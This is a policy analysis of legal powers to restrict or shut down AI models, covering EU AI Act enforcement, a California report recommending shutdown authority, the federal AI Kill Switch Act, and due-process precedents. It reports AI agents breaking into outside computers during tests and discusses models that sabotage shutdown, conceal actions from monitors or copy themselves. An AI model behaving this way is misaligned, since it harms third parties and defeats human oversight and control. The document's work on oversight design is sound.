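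In October, by contrast, Arab48 reported that the Commission was reviewing replies on safety and security from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones. One of the two accounts may have confused the sets, or the Commission may have sent safety questions to more companies than lawyers first thought. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Mätzler adds that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions.

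etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays the German technology site Heise, links the requests to the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's agents had used websites and communication channels against internal rules. That may explain the safety questions, but hardly the questions about copyright.

On 11 September the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By mentioning a recall in public, the Commission was using moral suasion backed by a statutory power.

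As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have announced a model evaluation, a restriction or a fine under these powers. It may have begun an evaluation privately, since the rules do not require it to announce one.

### Whether the power ensures quick action

The Commission's first four months show that a statutory power does not guarantee quick action. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, and the AI Office sent its questions about five weeks later. The US government took about a day to restrict Fable 5. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Commission, which had no enforcement powers for the first 12 days of those five weeks. By the time the Commission gained those powers, OpenAI had already stopped the tests.

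A withdrawal request would have done little about those tests anyway, because OpenAI was running them itself, partly on an unreleased research model that was not on the market. Arab48 reports that Virkkunen argues the Act covers a model's whole life cycle. That reading may allow the Commission to question a developer about its internal tests if the developer plans to release the model. It is much less clear that the Commission could stop the tests.

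#### Staff and access

Speed also depends on whether the AI Office can judge a model for itself. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, including technical experts, lawyers, economists and policy specialists. AISI has more than 100 technical staff and only a fraction of the AI Office's legal duties. In July the EU's legislators reminded the Commission to give the office enough permanent staff with technical expertise to work "within reasonable timeframes". In September, according to etailment, the Commission was still building secure environments for testing the most advanced models.

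Outside experts make up some of the difference. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, became the AI Office's lead scientific adviser. The scientific panel can also supply testers. But experts who join an investigation after an attack begins would need time to learn how the model works, and the developer might object that they were not independent.

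The AI Office had no access of its own to Claude Mythos Preview while AISI was publishing its results in April and May, which illustrates what the Commission could miss without a right of access. No EU body had access until June, when the cybersecurity agency ENISA got it, after the White House had resisted a wider release. Until August, the AI Office could not fine anyone for withholding access.

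The Commission could now demand access to a model on the European market. But the AI Act may not apply at all to a model that a developer offers only to American partners, even though an attacker could use it against European computers.

#### Leverage over American developers

The maximum fine, 3% of annual turnover, equals only about 11 days of revenue. For a developer that earns 20% of its revenue in the EU, that would be about 55 days of European sales. If the developer expected a withdrawal to last longer than that, it could lose less by refusing to withdraw and paying the fine, at least until the Commission fined it again. A daily penalty, like the one for AI systems, would remove that incentive.

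This calculation leaves out the developer's reputation and its other business with European regulators. The Commission has also shown it will fine large American companies. In July it fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, and in September Google changed how it presents search results, according to etailment.

If the White House asked developers to keep new models from the AI Office, as it reportedly did with testers at Britain's AISI in September, they might have to choose between a European fine and American export controls. The choice could be especially hard for model weights, because the Commission can demand access to them and US law probably treats giving them to a foreign official as an export. The AI Act gives the Commission a stronger position than AISI had in that dispute, but a developer would not necessarily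 fear the Commission more than its own government.

#### What developers may do before the Commission acts

Defenders of the Act can reply that it should influence companies long before anyone uses its strongest powers, as the enforcement pyramid predicts. Some evidence supports this. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* states that most developers of the most advanced models signed the Code before enforcement began and are implementing it. They accepted fixed deadlines for reporting incidents, where the Act had left the timing vague. TikTok's retreat over its rewards shows that a regulator's announced intention to act can be enough, at least when the company has little to lose.

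Signing a code is weaker evidence of influence than changing a release, though. No developer is known to have delayed or withdrawn a model because of the AI Act, whereas OpenAI publicly attributed its limited launch of GPT-5.6 to a request from the White House, which had no comparable statute. Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025 despite the prospect of enforcement.

The AI Office could provide better evidence by publishing, without company names, how many incidents developers reported each quarter and how many days each report took. If reporting became faster after August 2026, including among developers that had not signed the Code, the Commission's powers would be a likely cause. Outsiders could also see whether the AI Office acted on the reports.

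## Proposals for a statutory power to shut down AI models

The European Commission can tell a developer to withdraw a dangerous model from the EU market. No American official has a power written for that purpose, which is partly why the Commerce Department used export law against Fable 5. In July 2026 two members of Congress introduced a bill that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. In November a report commissioned by California's governor recommended a similar power for the state. Neither proposal had become law by early December.

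### What state law already requires

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, is mainly a transparency law. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) explains that large developers must publish frameworks describing how they assess catastrophic risks and manage safety incidents. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single event could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

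Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, according to the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack. Urgent reports must go to the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The state's attorney general enforces the statute and can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

Many worrying incidents fall outside this duty. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, so an agent that breaks into a company's computers without hurting anyone may not qualify. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to evade controls, but only if the deception happens outside testing and materially increases catastrophic risk.

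New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. Neither law is known to let officials order a developer to stop running a model.

California has also begun to regulate the people who check AI models. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes two laws that Newsom signed that year. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. If an auditor found a serious fault, the state would still need a separate power to make the developer act on it.

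### California's report of November 2026

Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to switch their models off. In September 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside computers, he asked state agencies how California could require such a "kill switch". The Government Operations Agency consulted the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, then answered in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, dated 16 November.

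The agency recommends that developers prepare to shut down their models and that the state have the power to order a shutdown. According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* (2026), a developer would prepare by working out with its cloud providers how to halt training, disable agents and restrict access. Independent specialists would test these plans regularly and check that a model could not resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.

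The developer would be responsible for containing a problem first, and state officials would step in only if the developer could not or would not contain it. UA.News reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that humans would lose control of the model. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it.

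Officials would have to lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what happened and update its safety guidance. This would improve on Commerce's handling of the Fable 5 order, which it lifted in June without publishing a comparable investigation.

Other recommendations would help officials learn of a danger in time. The normal deadline for reporting incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, CalMatters reports, and the requirement would cover more kinds of incident. Verification organisations would need state licences and would give regulators their unredacted findings. The state might also assign auditors to developers, so that auditors would not rely on the companies they audit for future work.

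The agency also wants the state to be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research. These measures could apply to a model that nobody outside the company has used.

The report has no legal force. Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December, and governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law". Anthropic's published comment welcomed the report's attention to independent evaluation but did not mention the shutdown power.

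### The federal AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced their bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors complain that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly" use an export law against Fable 5. They cite a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll concerned whether companies should be able to switch off their models, which is less controversial than whether a cabinet secretary should be able to force them to do so.

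The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power. It would apply to companies that offered such a system to others and had earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. A start-up could therefore fall outside the law during its first year of sales, even if its model was among the most capable. The secretary could change these definitions by rule.

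Covered companies would have to be able to cut off particular accounts, end all users' access, stop the model from answering and shut it down completely. They would report covered incidents within 15 days. The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after determining that one of the following had occurred:

- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
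- It did something its developer or operator had not intended, and this killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It concealed an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator had not intended, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Any order would have to be proportionate. The company would carry it out, preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where possible and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then verify compliance, inspecting the premises if necessary, which would be an improvement on orders that rely on companies to report their own compliance.

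A company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day, after notice and a chance for a hearing. That would ruin a company with revenue of $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day. If obeying the order would cost it a fifth of that, or $27 million a day, refusing and paying the fine would be cheaper. The secretary could also refer the case to the attorney general, who could ask a court to compel the company to comply. The threat of contempt would probably matter more than the fine.

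#### Triggers that are both too narrow and too broad

The bill might not have covered either of the events that its sponsors cite. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, an incident counts only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. The government could reply that red-teaming, as the bill defines it, takes place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a company would rely on that phrase.

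Fable 5 is a harder case for the sponsors because nobody has reported that the model hurt anyone or failed to follow a shutdown instruction. The secretary could use an emergency order only after an incident had occurred, not merely because a model had a dangerous ability and weak safeguards.

The loss-of-control trigger is also too broad, because it has no minimum level of harm. A coding agent that deleted a customer's files while pursuing the wrong goal could meet the definition, and only the proportionality requirement would stop the secretary from shutting down the whole model. Congress could fix both problems by excluding minor incidents and allowing an order when strong evidence shows that serious harm is imminent.

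The U.S. House of Representatives lists the bill, H.R. 9917, as introduced. On 6 August, Lieu urged Congress to pass it before the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce a new bill.

### Proposals to limit the power

Other proposals focus on limiting officials once they have such a power. The Atlantic Council wants the Commerce Department to publish criteria for restricting a model and Congress then to write them into law. The criteria would cover which abilities trigger a review, how severe a fault must be, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal. The Fable 5 order came without any published test, and these criteria would supply one. The details of a government benchmark could stay secret.

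Before suspending public access to a model, officials would have to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm". They would send it to the commerce and intelligence committees in both chambers of Congress within 48 hours. An emergency order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. These ideas come from sanctions and foreign investment law, which already require officials to make written findings and notify Congress.

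The expiry date is the most useful part, because officials must justify a restriction again after the first alarm has passed. The requirement of ongoing harm is harder to defend, because if a laboratory showed that a model could disable hospital computers, officials would have to wait until somebody used it that way. Requiring a finding of ongoing or imminent harm would avoid this delay and still exclude vague worries about what a model might do some day.

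Martijn Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes a specialised statutory body for AI security reviews, with its own emergency powers, proper funding and safeguards against industry influence. Allied countries would eventually recognise its reviews. He argues that even if officials' technical case about Fable 5 was sound, they should have had a standard process for evaluating it.

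Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for a government power to block releases, with protection against favouritism. Such a power would suit open-weight models, but it would also let officials help one company by delaying another. Safeguards would have to include at least the same tests for every developer, deadlines for decisions, and written reasons that a court could compare. Anthropic would benefit from such rules after its treatment in 2026, as would any smaller developer without connections in the administration.

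A proposed California ballot measure would let a new commission issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office's *All Initiatives*. In limited circumstances, the commission could also delay an expansion of an AI system's capabilities.

The table compares the three main designs.

| | California report | AI Kill Switch Act | Atlantic Council |
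|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic threat or serious risk of losing control | An incident that has already occurred | Broad, ongoing harm |
| Standard of proof | Compelling evidence | The secretary "determines"; no stated standard | Written finding under public criteria |
| Decision-maker | State officials | Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA | Commerce, on a CAISI finding |
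| Scope | Large developers' advanced models, possibly including training | Costly models from high-earning companies | Widely used commercial models |
| Immediate effect | Yes | Yes, as soon as practicable | After a notice period set in the criteria |
| Court review | Yes, with a possible temporary injunction | Yes, in the federal appeals court in Washington | A standard that courts could enforce |
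| Expiry | When the imminent danger passes | None stated | 30 days unless renewed |
| Afterwards | State investigation and new guidance | Compliance check and report to Congress | New evidence needed for renewal |

California's trigger is the best of the three for preventing a disaster, because officials could act before anyone was hurt. The federal bill has the clearest procedure for checking that a shutdown took place. The Atlantic Council's proposal does the most to prevent a temporary order from becoming permanent. A legislature could combine these features with little conflict.

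### Why officials may act before a hearing

The US Constitution forbids the federal and state governments from taking property without due process of law. This normally means a company gets a hearing before officials act against it, but courts have allowed emergency exceptions for more than a century.

In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), city inspectors decided that 47 barrels of poultry in a warehouse had gone bad and demanded them for destruction. The company refused, and officials stopped the warehouse from doing business. The company argued that the poultry could safely stay in cold storage until a hearing. The Supreme Court ruled for the city because a legislature could reasonably decide that keeping rotten food until a hearing was too risky.

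The owner could still sue the inspectors afterwards, and their opinion that the food was bad would not bind the court. If the food had been fit to eat, they would have had to pay for it. A developer today would find this remedy much less useful, because federal officials have broad immunity from such claims and the AI Kill Switch Act offers no compensation for a mistaken order. A quick decision to suspend the order would matter more to an AI company than a lawsuit years afterwards.

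The law challenged in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) is closer to the proposed AI laws. It required the Interior Department to stop a surface mine immediately if an inspection showed an imminent danger to the public or a risk of significant, imminent environmental harm. Mining companies complained that they got no hearing first, and pointed to mistaken orders. The Court upheld the law. It observed that errors occur in any regulatory programme, and that the question was whether the procedure could correct them fairly.

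The mining law had two strengths. It defined the danger in fairly objective terms, which limited an inspector's power to act on a hunch, and it provided quick review. An operator could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days, and an order to stop mining generally expired after 30 days unless officials had held a public hearing at or near the mine.

In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after his horse tested positive for a drug. The Supreme Court accepted that the state could suspend him before a full hearing. But it found the lack of a guaranteed prompt hearing afterwards unconstitutional, because he could have served the whole suspension before anyone decided whether it was justified. An AI shutdown as short as the 18-day Fable 5 order could also end before such a decision.

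The AI Kill Switch Act follows the mining law only in part. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order. The secretary would then have five days to answer, and a failure to answer would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the appeals court within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court to rule and no expiry date for the order. A judge could probably suspend the order under general law, but the bill does not specify when.

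These gaps would give a developer's lawyers plenty to argue about during an emergency, but they would not necessarily make the bill unconstitutional, because a court that moved quickly could provide the review the Constitution requires. A safer law would require a hearing, perhaps within three days, before someone other than the official who issued the order. The order would also expire after 30 days unless officials proved their case. California's report comes closer to this, since it expects developers to seek temporary injunctions.

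### How likely a disaster should be before officials act

A simple calculation shows why officials might reasonably shut down a model that is probably safe. Suppose a three-day shutdown costs $60 million in lost business and disruption, and that it would prevent a disaster costing $5 billion. Let p be the probability of the disaster. The shutdown is worth its cost if

p × $5 billion > $60 million

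The expected benefit equals the cost when p is 1.2% and exceeds it when p is higher. This calculation assumes that the shutdown always works and harms nobody else. The next table relaxes those assumptions one at a time, using invented figures.

| Added assumption | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2% |
| The shutdown has only a 50% chance of preventing the disaster | 2.4% |
| Defenders also lose $90 million because they cannot use the model to fix flaws | 6.0% |
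| Each false alarm also costs $100 million later | 9.6% |

The second row halves the expected benefit to $2.5 billion because an attacker may, for example, already have a copy of the model or switch to another one. In the third row, the total cost rises to $150 million, which is 6% of $2.5 billion.

The last row needs another step, because officials pay the extra $100 million only if there was no danger after all. This cost stands for developers who stop cooperating and users who ignore the next warning. The shutdown breaks even when

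p × $2.5 billion = $150 million + (1 − p) × $100 million

which gives a probability of about 9.6%. This is eight times the starting figure, although the disaster itself is just as bad.

Repeated false alarms are a problem even without that extra cost. If officials shut down models whenever the probability of disaster was 1.2%, they would do so about 83 times for every disaster they prevented. Those shutdowns would cost $5 billion in total, the same as the disaster, but most officials would lose their jobs after the first ten false alarms.

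An 18-day shutdown at the same daily cost would come to $360 million and raise the threshold from 1.2% to 7.2%. If officials could remove the danger by disabling one feature at a cost of $6 million, the threshold would be only 0.12%. This is a good argument for the graduated measures in both the Californian and federal proposals, because officials could restrict a feature on weak evidence and save a full shutdown for stronger evidence or a greater danger.

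The cost of the disaster is probably the hardest number to estimate. If it is $500 million instead of $5 billion, the starting threshold rises tenfold, to 12%. Officials will rarely know which estimate is right on the first evening, so they should write down a range and show whether the decision changes within it.

The calculation also shows a problem with California's standard of compelling evidence. If a court read it as requiring that a disaster be more likely than not, officials would have to ignore a 10% risk of a $5 billion loss. The state could instead require compelling evidence of the facts behind the risk, such as test results or logs of an agent's actions, and set a separate, lower threshold for how likely the disaster must be.

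### Objections and replies

#### Political abuse and free speech

Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, thinks a kill-switch law is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop a cyber intrusion, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). The loss-of-control trigger is broad enough that a president who disliked a developer could ask the homeland security secretary to find that an incident had occurred.

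Rasser replies that the present system is already open to this kind of abuse. He considers it industry capture when officials base their decisions on companies' unchecked claims, as they did in June.

Rasser is right about the present system, but a new law would not automatically replace it. The AI Kill Switch Act leaves export controls in place, so an administration could still choose whichever power gave a company less chance to object. Congress could reduce this risk by making the new power the only way to take a deployed model offline for safety reasons. It could also require the government to publish its reasons, since the bill's only automatic disclosure is a report to Congress that has no deadline.

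A shutdown also stops millions of lawful conversations, which raises a free-speech problem if a model's answers count as protected speech. The government would have the better argument when an AI agent has attacked someone. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop because of prostitution on the premises, even though this also stopped the sale of books. The state objected to conduct that had nothing to do with what the shop sold.

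The argument is weaker if officials shut down a model because of what it tells people. Instructions for attacking a power grid are dangerous because of their content, and a court might insist on a narrower measure, such as blocking those answers. California's requirement to use the least restrictive measure would help the state in such a case.

#### Federal preemption

Congress can override state law, and in June a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft bill that would bar state laws "targeting artificial intelligence model development", according to Reuters' *US House lawmakers release draft bill to prohibit state AI rules* (2026). Clubic's *Les États-Unis veulent pouvoir couper une IA jugée hors de contrôle* reports that the ban would last three years and that 36 state attorneys general had already rejected federal preemption on that scale.

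If the draft became law in that form, it would probably block California's proposed cap on recursive self-improvement, which concerns how developers build models. An order to stop a model already in use might survive, because it targets deployment. Developers would argue that a duty to build a shutdown mechanism also affects development, and courts would have to decide which rules count as regulating development.

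Without such a law, a developer could still argue that California was deciding what people in other states may use. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in 2023 when it upheld a California pork law that mostly affected farmers elsewhere. Still, one federal standard would suit a national emergency better than 50 state standards. The case for California acting first is that Congress has not yet passed a standard, and the state could write its law to give way once Congress does.

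#### Technical capacity and voluntary disclosure

Officials cannot use a shutdown power well if they do not understand the model. The Atlantic Council describes CAISI as underfunded and without a confirmed director. CISA specialises in defending networks. The federal bill requires the secretary to consult the commerce secretary but does not mention CAISI. It also sets aside no money for new staff, though it gives the department only 90 days to write its first rules.

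Officials would need less expertise if they were asked easier questions, such as whether a model ignored a shutdown instruction rather than what it could do to a power grid. California's licensed auditors could supply the remaining expertise, as long as they had examined the model before the emergency.

Thierer also worries that companies will do what the government requires and then stop competing on safety. This could happen if the law specified technical measures. It is less likely if the law instead required companies to show in regular tests that a shutdown works, because they would have to keep their methods up to date to pass. Mark Beall, whose AI Policy Network supports the bill, argues that reliable controls would help companies sell AI for higher-stakes work.

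Developers may also tell officials less if a disclosure can lead to a shutdown. To address this, the Atlantic Council proposes that the threshold for a review should not depend on what companies volunteer. Compulsory reporting helps if it also covers incidents that cause no physical harm. The federal bill would keep company submissions out of public records and make voluntary disclosure a factor in setting fines. California's report would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, who could reveal what a company had hidden.

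None of this would preserve the informal conversations in which an engineer mentions a problem that nobody yet understands. A government could protect some of that candour by letting an evaluator keep early discussions confidential unless they revealed an imminent danger, but officials with the power to act would then sometimes hear about a problem later.

#### Models beyond the state's reach

According to Al Bayan, California's report concedes that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable. The federal bill targets companies that offer models as a service, and neither proposal would reach a foreign group running a downloaded model on its own machines.

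This could make matters worse in some emergencies. If attackers could switch to a foreign model, shutting down the best American one might mainly hurt defenders, as in the third row of the calculation. An incremental-risk test would help officials avoid such a shutdown.

The power would still have some use despite this limit, because developers can switch off closed-weight models. In August Lieu justified his bill by pointing out that advanced closed-weight models were already hacking other companies without permission. For open-weight models already in circulation, officials could ask cloud companies to cut off particular users running a dangerous copy.
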